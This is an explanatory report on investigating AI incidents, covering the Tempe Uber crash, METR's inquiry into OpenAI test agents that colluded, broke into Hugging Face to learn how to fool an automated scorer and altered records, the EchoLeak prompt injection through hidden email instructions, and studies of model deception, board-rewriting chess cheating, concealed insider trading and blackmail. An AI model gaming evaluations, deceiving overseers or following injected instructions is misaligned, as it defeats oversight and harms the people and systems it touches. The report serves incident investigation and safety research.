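Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. A wrong date can lead an investigator to think that an incident happened after the vendor fixed a flaw when it happened before the fix, and a wrong model name can lead them to request the wrong logs. Language models did most of the checking, and a person decided the cases in which no agent could confirm a source, so the check may have missed some errors.

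One of the two contradicted reports concerned a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relied on the newspaper Aftonbladet. Aftonbladet's sources said the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had wiped the finished season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI.

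The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's account changed within a day. The broadcaster first said it knew nothing of an AI explanation. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted on its own, and at about 3 p.m. TV4 announced that it had found human error. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the director did not rule out AI involvement altogether.

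A primary source is closer to the events but can have an interest in how people understand them. TV4 has not published the details of its investigation. Its explanation is also compatible with part of the original story, because the human mistake may have been letting an agent delete files. The agent's role can't be determined from the public evidence. There is stronger evidence that the failed backup contributed to the loss, because TV4 itself says the backup failed, and a working one would have saved the edit regardless of who or what deleted it.

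### Building the timeline

Multilinear Events Sequencing is one of several charting methods in *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on incident investigation. The investigator writes a block for each event with an actor, an action and a time, and leaves out adjectives and adverbs that pass judgement. "The agent carelessly ordered ten times the dose" becomes "At 2.58 a.m. the agent sent an order for 50 mg." Each actor gets a row, so that simultaneous events line up. The investigator then checks whether the earlier events were necessary for each later one, and whether together they were enough to cause it, since something is missing from the chart if they were not.

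The plain wording also helps against hindsight bias, since a later reader could mistake a judgment like "carelessly" for an observation. The timeline should continue past the harm. If the nurse noticed the bleeding at 4 a.m. and the antidote arrived at 6, the delay may have made the injury worse.

A fatal crash shows how much a timeline can change an investigation. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road when an Uber test vehicle hit and killed her. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Most of the times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental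 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the details of how the system tracked Herzberg come from BTW Media.

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 19 minutes | Starts driving the vehicle | Has put her phone at the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg | Looks away from the road for most of the next five seconds |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Keeps changing its classification of her and discards useful tracking history each time | Still looking down |
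| 1.2 seconds | Determines that she is in the vehicle's path, too late to stop within its braking limits | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Does not brake hard, because its design leaves emergencies to the operator | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Still in motion, at 39 mph on impact | Begins to steer left |

Within days of the crash, IEEE Spectrum's *Uber Robocar Kills Pedestrian, Despite Presence of Safety Driver* reported in an update that video suggested Herzberg had darted out too quickly for the car or the operator to react. The local police chief thought Uber was probably not at fault. But the vehicle's data later showed it had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or hit her with less force.

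Official times can change too. KQED, reporting on the board's preliminary findings, said the system detected the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact and determined that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. The difference between 1.3 and 1.2 seconds is two metres of travel at 45 mph. Each timeline entry should therefore give its source and indicate whether the figure is preliminary.

### Listing causes before accepting any

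Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and system prompt. *Contextual factors* come from the task and surroundings, such as an unclear request or a faulty tool. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the label does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. For the overdose, an investigator might list training data with few handwritten decimals, a smudge on the page and a failure to notice the decimal point. All three could apply, because a cognitive error usually results from system or contextual factors.

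They treat each possible cause as a hypothesis and link it to the records that could test it. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. Public sources show that the software around the model failed to stop the attack. But the model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request, or it may have recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft might need different fixes for these two failures. Outsiders can't tell them apart without the logs and the model's written reasoning, and even that reasoning may not match what drove the model's behaviour.

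Dehghantanha and Homayoun list possible causes drawn mostly from computer security, including corrupted training data, hidden triggers planted in a model, hostile instructions in text that an agent reads, and the substitution of one model for another. They also include the null hypothesis that the model worked as its developer built it and nobody attacked it.

Every list of possible causes should include the system working as its developers built it, with no attacker involved. Of 72 incidents in the collection by Wang and colleagues that caused harm in practice, 62 had no attacker. The Tempe crash, in which someone died although the software did what its developers had built it to do, also fits this pattern. Fortune (2019) reported, from the NTSB's documents, that Uber had not programmed the vehicle to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

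Someone may still be responsible if the null hypothesis is true, because a system can work as built and still be hazardous. For example, the hospital's agent might misread decimals because its developer never trained it on doctors' handwriting. An investigator also needs evidence for the null hypothesis beyond a failed search for an attacker. If the hospital has no logs, nobody can rule out that an intruder changed the order. The null hypothesis becomes much more likely if a clean copy of the same version repeatedly misreads the same note.

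A list of possible causes is more useful if it also records what evidence would count against each one and who has that evidence. For example, the infusion pump's memory could rule out a slip by the nurse, and the hospital can check it the same morning. Corrupted training data may take months to rule out, and only the developer can do it. Keeping both causes on the list makes the hospital less likely to conclude that the nurse made a mistake just because the pump was easier to check.

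### Three methods applied to the Tempe crash

Investigators have many ways to organise a list of causes. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) compared eight of them on the Tempe crash, but it was published eight months before the final official report. The board's findings in that report provide a better test of which causes each method identifies.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's group also contributed because it had poor procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board traced all three problems to the group's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk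 while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. It ruled out the operator's experience, fatigue and drug use, as well as the vehicle's mechanical condition.

**Fault trees.** A fault tree has the harm at the top and the failures that could produce it underneath. Under an AND gate, all the failures must occur together. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. A simple tree for Tempe has an AND gate at the top, with four branches:

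- Herzberg crosses in front of the vehicle.
- The automated system does not stop in time. It doesn't predict her path early enough, and its design rules out emergency braking at the last moment.
- The operator does not act in time, because she is looking at her phone.
- Volvo's own emergency braking does not act, because Uber has switched it off.

A fault tree is good at showing that several safeguards failed together. Its OR gates also let an investigator keep rival explanations open. When fuel caught fire on the cargo ship *Nanticoke* in 1999, either of two hot engine parts could have ignited it. A fault tree can include both. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* points out that a Multilinear Events Sequencing chart cannot show "one or the other".

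Fault trees are less suited to analysing organisations. Stanton criticises them as linear and says they lead people to look for faulty components and emphasise human error. An analyst can also overlook links between branches. Suppose that an automated system misses one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 and that drivers look away 5% of the time. Multiplying the two rates implies that both fail in one of every 20,000 crossings. But if drivers look away 30% of the time because they trust a system that usually copes, both fail in about one of every 3,300.

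Hindsight can bias a fault tree because the analyst starts from a known death and draws only the branches that lead to it, which makes the route look more obvious than it was beforehand. The analyst can also claim too much by using an AND gate. Putting the disabled Volvo brakes under one implies that the brakes would have prevented the collision, whereas the NTSB found that switching them off removed a layer of safety and increased the risks of testing. The analyst would need a simulation or a test to support the stronger claim.

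The computer scientist Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed **Why-Because Analysis** in the 1990s. The analyst works backwards from the accident, asking why each event happened, and links two events only if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one (the but-for test). The analyst then checks whether the causes leading to each event were together enough to produce it. The result is a graph in which one cause can have several effects.

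For Tempe, the link from the phone to the collision has good support, because the board judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The second check shows that the phone cannot be the whole explanation, since it distracted the operator throughout a 19-minute drive, nearly all of which passed without a collision. The graph must also include Herzberg's crossing and the automated system's failure to predict her path. The method also separates well-supported links from doubtful ones. The board said only that drugs had "possibly" affected Herzberg's decision to cross there, so the graph should include the crossing but mark its link to drugs as uncertain.

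Broad conditions are harder to include in the graph. Nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened if Arizona had supervised testing better, so a strict analyst might leave the state out, even though the board named it as a contributor.

Hindsight can bias how an analyst imagines the alternative to what happened. "If the operator had been attentive" could mean that she watched the road continuously for 19 minutes, or that she glanced around like an ordinary driver. Someone who knows exactly where Herzberg appeared will find it easy to imagine an operator looking there. The analyst should define the alternative before deciding what it would have changed.

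**CAST.** Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of events. The analyst maps who was supposed to control what. In Tempe, the state was responsible for overseeing the company, the company for overseeing the operator and the automated system, and the operator for watching the system as it drove. The analyst then asks what each was responsible for, what information each had, and why their actions made sense at the time.

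CAST directs the analyst to causes beyond the operator's phone use. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber's group had not adequately recognised that risk. The analyst would then ask why the company relied so heavily on an operator whose job made distraction likely. CAST also leads the analyst to examine federal policy, which, as the NTSB observed, gave no means of evaluating an automated driving system.

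But finding weak oversight does not show that it contributed to this crash. Arizona's oversight was presumably just as weak on days without a fatal crash. CAST therefore works well for finding hazards, but an investigator needs a separate test to decide which ones contributed. Hindsight can also bias the analysis, because after an accident it is easy to see which control was missing and to call the existing ones inadequate. Leveson's question about why people's actions made sense to them is a useful safeguard, provided the analyst answers it from documents written before the crash.

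| NTSB finding | Fault tree | Why-Because graph | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was looking at her phone | A failed safeguard | A well-supported link | A starting point for asking why she stopped watching |
| The system never classified Herzberg correctly | A failed safeguard | A link, if correct classification would have led to braking in time | A limitation that the company should have managed |
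| The company assessed risks poorly | Usually missing | Hard to test | Central |
| Arizona's oversight was insufficient | Usually missing | Hard to test | Central |
| Drugs may have affected Herzberg's judgement | A possible branch | An unproven link | Easy to overlook |

For most AI incidents, it seems sensible to use CAST to widen the list of causes and Why-Because Analysis to test which ones mattered. A fault tree is most useful when several safeguards failed together or when two explanations remain possible. In the overdose case, the hospital would use CAST to examine why its pharmacists corrected eleven tenfold doses without reporting a pattern. It would then apply the but-for test by asking whether a report would have led anyone to stop the twelfth.

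### What limited the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about what the investigators could not do.

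OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. (Forlini's 2026 Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, when almost all the material dates from.) The scope excluded similar behaviour in training since May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry. The investigators could therefore make findings about what the agents did in July, but not a full finding about what OpenAI knew, because the earlier warnings fell outside the agreed dates.

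The plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total, and the extra time changed the report substantially. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that exchanged messages but took no part in the attack. The investigators later received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

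To estimate what was still missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also altered some of the records. The team could not run tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their access was therefore partial, but it was unusually rich because it included the agents' written reasoning, most of which came from that model.

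OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed the public one to quote only 30 verbatim. METR says on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know it considered the question. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

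The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced more than a thousand pages. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported differences that did not exist between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

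Another difficulty was that about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model the investigators were using. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand and reported less confidence than they would have in a simpler case. Other teams could have people read a random sample of transcripts in full before seeing any AI summary, which would at least give an error rate for the summaries.

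Even with these limits, the investigation changed the account of what happened. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described an attempt to steal test answers. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A company that believed the first account might have responded only by guarding its answers better.

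### Who should investigate

A company that investigates its own AI system knows the system best but also has the most to lose from the findings. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of what they learn and may not use the best methods of causal analysis. GovAI argues that the voluntary inquiries into recent incidents produced useful lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. It wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

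According to The Decoder, METR proposes that independent researchers lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. They would need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had much less access than this in the Hugging Face case.

Investigators who depend on an invitation also have to consider whether they will be invited again. METR admits that its team worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB does not need an invitation, because Congress requires it to investigate. In the Tempe case it criticised the operator, the company, the state and the lack of detailed federal guidance. That investigation took 20 months, and an AI developer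 may release several models in that time.

Companies have real reasons to limit outside investigations. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it restricted quotations and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI was also still conducting its own investigation while METR's team was on site. More generally, Ezell and colleagues point to users' privacy, confidentiality agreements and uncertainty about whether detailed records could expose a company to liability. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months of staff time.

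Most of these reasons support limiting what investigators publish. They are much weaker reasons for letting the company choose which dates and questions to examine, since investigators can read confidential material without publishing it. Liability is a harder problem, because a company that fears a lawsuit may keep fewer records. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Investigators also need technical help as well as independence, because regulators may lack the expertise and outsiders will still need the developer's engineers to explain the data. METR's team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

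At the hospital, the vendor will have to supply the agent's logs and explain them. But if the vendor also sets the scope of the investigation and limits it to the night of the overdose, the investigators will never see the test results from March or the release note from May.

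## Showing that the hazard existed and was known

The hospital investigators list as one possible cause that the agent misreads decimal points in handwritten notes. To show that this hazard existed, they need evidence, beyond the overdose itself, that the agent had this flaw that night. They also need evidence that somebody had noticed the flaw, or could have, to show that it was known.

### Stating the hazard narrowly

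Investigators should start by describing the hazard in a way that evidence could refute. In a hypothetical case, a company's coding agent is meant to work on a test copy of the customer database, but one morning the real records are gone. No evidence could refute the description "the agent is unreliable", because every system fails sometimes and a month of good work might just be luck.

"The agent can write to the production database from its test environment" is a much better description of a hazard because an engineer can test it directly. The engineer can restore the test environment as it was on the morning of the incident, log in with the agent's credentials and try to add a harmless row to the production database. If the database rejects the write, the hazard was absent and the investigators need another explanation. One careful attempt is usually enough because permissions rarely change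 between attempts.

A description can also be too narrow. "The agent misreads the note this doctor wrote at 2.50 a.m." only repeats an allegation about the incident. Nobody could have tested for it or known about it the day before. The description should state something that could have been true before the incident.

### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence of a hazard would exist even if nobody had been hurt. Harm affects what people look for and how they interpret what they find, so investigators can rank evidence by how independent it is of the harm.

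1. **Dated test results from before the incident.** These include system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. (Anthropic's earlier system cards matter in a case discussed later.) Whoever ran the tests didn't know that this incident would happen.
2. **Earlier incidents and near misses.** The pharmacists corrected eleven tenfold doses before the overdose. But they made each record because something had gone wrong, and they may have guessed at the cause.
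3. **Design documents.** The developer wrote them before the incident, but they describe what it meant to build. The investigators also decide which passages look dangerous after learning of the harm.
4. **Tests of the preserved system after the incident.** Investigators choose these tests because of the harm, and they may keep trying until something fails.

Evidence can be stronger or weaker than its rank suggests. A test of the preserved version on 2,000 notes ranks low but may be better evidence than a vague sentence in a system card, especially if the investigators decide beforehand how many notes to use and what counts as an error. The vendor's March test ranks high but may be weak evidence if the vendor ran it on an older version of the agent or on unusually neat handwriting.

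### The ATSB's existence criteria

The ATSB's 2008 guidance has ten criteria for deciding whether a suspected factor existed. The table applies seven of them to the agent.

| Criterion | What investigators might find |
|---|---|
| Direct evidence | In March the vendor measured 2 misread decimal points in every 1,000 handwritten notes. |
| Sources or reasons | The training data contained few handwritten decimals. |
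| Predictability | The software shrinks each scan so much that a faint decimal point must disappear. |
| Comparison with a known standard | The errors follow the same pattern as at another hospital, where the vendor confirmed the flaw. |
| Unfulfilled expectations | Wards with more handwritten notes should have had more tenfold corrections, but they didn't. |
| Unexpected evidence | The agent read hundreds of fainter decimal points correctly that week. |
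| Alternative explanations | Separate software that converts units could also have dropped the decimal point. |

The last three kinds of evidence are useful because they can count against the claim that the hazard existed. Investigators who have spent a week looking for a flaw tend to collect the first four kinds without being asked.

The bureau illustrates the comparison criterion with a Beech Super King Air that crashed in September 2000. The effects on the pilot's speech closely matched those in an earlier incident, in which investigators knew the pilot had been short of oxygen. The bureau warns that such patterns can vary because some people are more susceptible than others. Investigators of the AI agent would need to check whether the two hospitals ran the same version with the same settings.

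Another criterion is whether the factor has a known history. If it has none, the bureau says investigators may need further justification from other evidence. This makes sense for a mature aircraft, but a new AI system has little history, so the lack of earlier reports is weaker evidence that the hazard was absent.

The remaining two criteria are symptoms of the factor and other events that tend to accompany it. The bureau warns against circular arguments when using its criteria on symptoms and sources. For example, investigators can't use someone's lack of knowledge as their only evidence of poor training, and then use the poor training as their only evidence that the person lacked knowledge.

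An investigator can easily make the same mistake about the overdose. They might argue in a circle, concluding that the agent must have misread the note because it is bad at decimals, then citing the overdose as evidence that it is bad at decimals.

The ward's logs could show that the agent misread this note, but showing that it misreads such notes in general requires separate evidence, which the vendor's March test could provide. Investigators can check for circular reasoning by setting aside everything in the file that exists only because the patient bled. If nothing that remains supports the hazard's existence, they have not yet established it.

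### What a clean test record is worth

If the vendor had instead tested the agent on 300 handwritten notes and found no errors, it might reasonably have offered this result as evidence that the hazard didn't exist.

If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is about 0.049, or roughly 5%. At any higher error rate, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty, so the test rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. The upper limit at this confidence level after *n* clean trials is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

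An error rate of 1% would produce five wrong doses a day at a hospital that sends 500 handwritten notes a day straight to the pharmacy. At the rate assumed so far, 2 errors in 1,000, the agent would pass the 300-note test 55% of the time (0.998³⁰⁰). A reviewer who started with a 10% probability that the agent had a flaw of this size should lower it only to about 6% after a clean test. The vendor would need about 1,500 notes without an error to rule out a rate of 2 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

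The calculation also assumes that the 300 trials are independent and relevant. If the vendor had the agent read 30 notes ten times each, and it read each note the same way every time, the test contained only 30 independent trials. The limit is then almost 10% instead of 1%. The limit is also almost 10% if 270 of the 300 notes were typed, because only the other 30 tested the suspected hazard. If none of the notes had a smudge, the result sets no limit on how often the agent misreads smudged ones.

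A failure is more informative than a pass, because one confirmed misreading shows that the preserved version can misread a decimal point.

### Anecdotes and missing controls

Researchers disagree about how much evidence they need to say that a model has a dangerous tendency. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2025), compares studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. The ape research relied heavily on anecdotes about impressive individual signs. It collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

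Their best example of an AI anecdote is the widely repeated story that OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and pretended to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, because the model couldn't. The prompts and the transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

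Summerfield and colleagues also argue that many studies lack proper controls. They accept that OpenAI's o3 was cheating in one study when it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. But the study defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones. In other studies, researchers tell a model to complete a task at all costs and also to shut down. A model that wavers between these instructions sounds sinister, so they suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better.

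Some of the criticised researchers had made modest claims. In one study, a model made an insider trade and hid this from its manager. The researchers wrote that they were not estimating how likely this was in practice, and treated their single example as "an existence proof". Summerfield and colleagues accept that there are good theoretical reasons to think scheming is possible, that the field is good at releasing data and code, and that more papers now include controls. They recommend reporting how often the behaviour occurred alongside any striking example.

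Their objection to contrived stories also has less force against the Hugging Face attack, because the systems that OpenAI's agents broke into were real.

The reply about existence proofs seems right for an existence finding, provided that the finding includes the conditions. One study reported that a model blackmailed an employee in a scenario that put the model under strong pressure and left it no other way to reach its goal. If the result is well documented, it shows that the model can do this under such conditions. A company whose deployment creates those conditions then has a hazard, whether the model was "scheming" or just following its instructions too literally. The result doesn't show how the model behaves under less pressure.

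The criticism about controls also applies to investigators' own tests. If the preserved agent misreads 2 of 1,000 handwritten notes, the investigators should have clerks read the same notes. If the clerks make the same mistakes, the problem may be the doctors' handwriting, a hazard that replacing the agent wouldn't remove.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Once investigators have shown that the hazard existed, "they knew" can still mean several things.

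A test report, email or meeting note can prove that a party knew of the hazard, by showing that someone there had identified it. The vendor's March measurement is an example. The finding should name the person or team and give the date, because an engineer may have known of a hazard that the people who decided to sell the product never heard about.

**A party may have had the evidence to know of a hazard**, as with the hospital's eleven corrections. Investigators should look for such evidence beyond automated alerts, because complaints and support tickets may contain warnings that a company's dashboards missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reviewer who hasn't heard about the overdose should judge whether a competent person would have recognised the pattern.

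**What people in the field knew.** Suppose a journal article from the previous year reported that language models often lose handwritten decimal points. The vendor could have found the article, which may matter in court if the vendor argues that nobody could have discovered the defect. But the article doesn't show that the vendor knew. Investigators would need evidence that the article reached the company, such as an email in which an engineer shared it. Without such evidence, they should record the article separately, as knowledge in the field.

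### Matching a warning to the incident

An earlier warning supports a finding that a party knew of the hazard if the party had the warning before the incident and it describes the same mechanism, under similar conditions, with harm of similar severity. The table applies this test to the overdose.

| Possible warning | Same mechanism? | Similar conditions? | Similar severity? | Before the overdose? |
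|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's March test, with 2 misread decimals per 1,000 notes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because 5.0 becomes 50 | Yes |
| Vendor's May release note on "occasional transcription errors" | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Eleven tenfold doses that pharmacists corrected | Probably, though nobody traced the cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General article on AI errors in medicine | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
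| Investigators' own test in August | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A warning's severity is the harm it warned of, whether or not that harm occurred, so the eleven corrections count as warnings of serious harm. The August test is good evidence that the hazard existed, but the vendor can't have learned of the hazard from it in May.

The test conditions don't have to be identical to those of the incident. Investigators should ask whether a difference would have given a sensible person reason to think the warning didn't apply. If the vendor's March test used notes in blue ink and the doctor wrote in black, the difference is no reason to ignore the warning, but it might be one if the vendor tested notes with Arabic numerals and the hospital used another script.

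### How a long list can predict anything

Vague warnings often look like much better predictions after an incident. Suppose the vendor keeps a list of 24 broad risks, such as "inaccurate output" and "overreliance by users". The overdose fits both. A critic could cite the list to argue that the vendor knew of the hazard, and the vendor could cite it to argue that it had warned its customers.

Suppose each of the 24 entries has an independent 10% chance of loosely fitting any given incident. At least one entry will then fit 92% of incidents (1 − 0.9²⁴). A vendor that had never heard of the decimal-point problem would therefore be almost as likely to have a matching entry as one that had studied it for months. Even if a vendor that knew of the problem would always have a matching entry, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.09.

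Broad categories help people find similar cases, and for that purpose it is an advantage if nearly everything fits somewhere. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, sorts AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and Sidhu and colleagues report that a public incident tracker uses the same categories. They also list, as an open problem, how to resolve the mismatch between categories meant for future risks and records of past incidents.

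Investigators can test a vendor's list of hazards by giving it to someone who doesn't know the case, along with ten incident descriptions, only one of which involves the vendor. If the list seems to predict all ten, it is not evidence that the vendor knew about this hazard. An entry that gives the 2 in 1,000 error rate, names a person responsible and describes a planned fix would be much stronger evidence.

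### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the crash and the alleged defects

A lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, depended partly on which earlier crashes counted as warnings. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent to look for a dropped phone, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing next to it.

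Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- a geofence that would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
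- a camera to check that he was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

These are narrow claims, and Tesla did not dispute that the car lacked the features. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs played a recorded interview in which Tesla's representative admitted that, as of 2019, automatic emergency braking would not activate in a T-intersection collision. The admission is good evidence of a limitation because it concerns the design and doesn't depend on what happened to McGee.

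A hazard can exist without being a legal defect, and the two sides disagreed about whether the missing features made the car defective. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that the car met 2019 industry standards and that no car had the combination of features the plaintiffs proposed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce added that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars brake for threats that weren't there, and that the design should not be called unsafe based on hindsight.

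### Which earlier crashes counted as notice

The plaintiffs wanted to use other Autopilot crashes to show that Tesla had notice of the problem, meaning that it had been warned. Judge Beth Bloom asked for eight kinds of information about each crash, including the car's model and year, the date, whether Autopilot was on, how its version differed from McGee's, the type of collision and the alleged defect. The table summarises her rulings, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) and *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025).

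| Earlier crashes | What the plaintiffs said | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, 2016 | The driver relied too much on Autopilot and stopped paying attention for a long time. | Admitted |
| Kanagawa, Japan | The car sped up after the vehicle ahead moved aside, and failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians. | Admitted |
| Banner, 2019 | The car hit a truck crossing its path, and neither the driver nor Autopilot braked or steered away. | Admitted |
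| 211 frontal crashes in a report by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator | Autopilot was on, the driver was inattentive, and something was in the car's path. | Excluded on 13 July. A week later, admitted only as evidence of notice, and only for crashes before McGee's. |
| 18 crashes in Tesla's written answers | The same general pattern. | Excluded on 13 July. A week later, the answers were admitted without further detail. |

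(Tesla's motion gives the number in the last row as eight.)

Tesla argued that even the first three crashes were too different. None of those drivers was pressing the accelerator, had a hand on the wheel or had briefly looked away to pick something up, and none hit a vehicle parked sideways beside the road. The judge replied that all three drivers were distracted even though Tesla's system was supposed to monitor them. One was watching a film, one was asleep, and nobody knew what had distracted the third. She left the jury to decide how much the differences mattered.

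Tesla's point about the accelerator holds for only one of the alleged defects. Tesla said that pressing the accelerator disabled automatic emergency braking. If so, crashes in which nobody pressed it are a poor match for a claim that the brakes should have worked. But Tesla could still have learned from those crashes that its monitoring let drivers stop paying attention. Investigators should therefore compare each warning with a particular hazard instead of looking for a crash that resembles the incident in every way.

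The 211 crashes were harder to judge because the plaintiffs at first gave no dates, models or details of the collisions. The judge could not tell which crashes came before McGee's or how they happened. On reconsideration, she accepted a looser test of similarity for evidence used only to show notice. Tesla objected that the federal appeals court for the region had never approved a looser test, and that the plaintiffs' general description didn't show what had caused any of the crashes.

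The tests differ for a good reason. When an earlier crash is used to prove that a defect existed, it matters a great deal whether that defect caused the crash. But a company can receive a warning before anyone has established the cause, as the hospital did each time a pharmacist corrected a tenfold dose. Tesla's objection still has some force, because "the driver was inattentive and hit something" could describe many crashes that have little to do with Autopilot's design. A warning in those terms meets the date condition and probably the severity condition, but it identifies the mechanism only loosely.

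The judge gave two reasons for thinking the crashes had more in common than this. In a 2023 report to NHTSA, Tesla had said that the problem of inattentive drivers applied to every model with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA had also found that the defect existed regardless of model, year, or version of the hardware or software. Documents from 2023 can help to show that crashes before 2019 involved the same problem, but they can't show what Tesla knew in 2019.

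For software, knowledge gained after the sale may also be relevant. Under Florida law, juries judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the company made the product. But the judge noted that Tesla could update cars remotely, so warnings that arrived after McGee bought his car could still be relevant. For the hospital's agent, a warning in June matters if the vendor could have sent out a fix before the overdose.

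The jury didn't hear all the evidence about warnings. US law bars NTSB board reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so that nobody has a reason to influence their wording. The plaintiffs could use the factual reports of individual NTSB investigators, but not the board's conclusions about the Brown crash or its safety recommendations. An investigator outside court isn't bound by this rule, and should check whether an official recommendation reached the company and how the company responded.

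### What the jury decided about Tesla's knowledge

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation, after the reduction for McGee's share, and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's complaint about the other crashes did not persuade her, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

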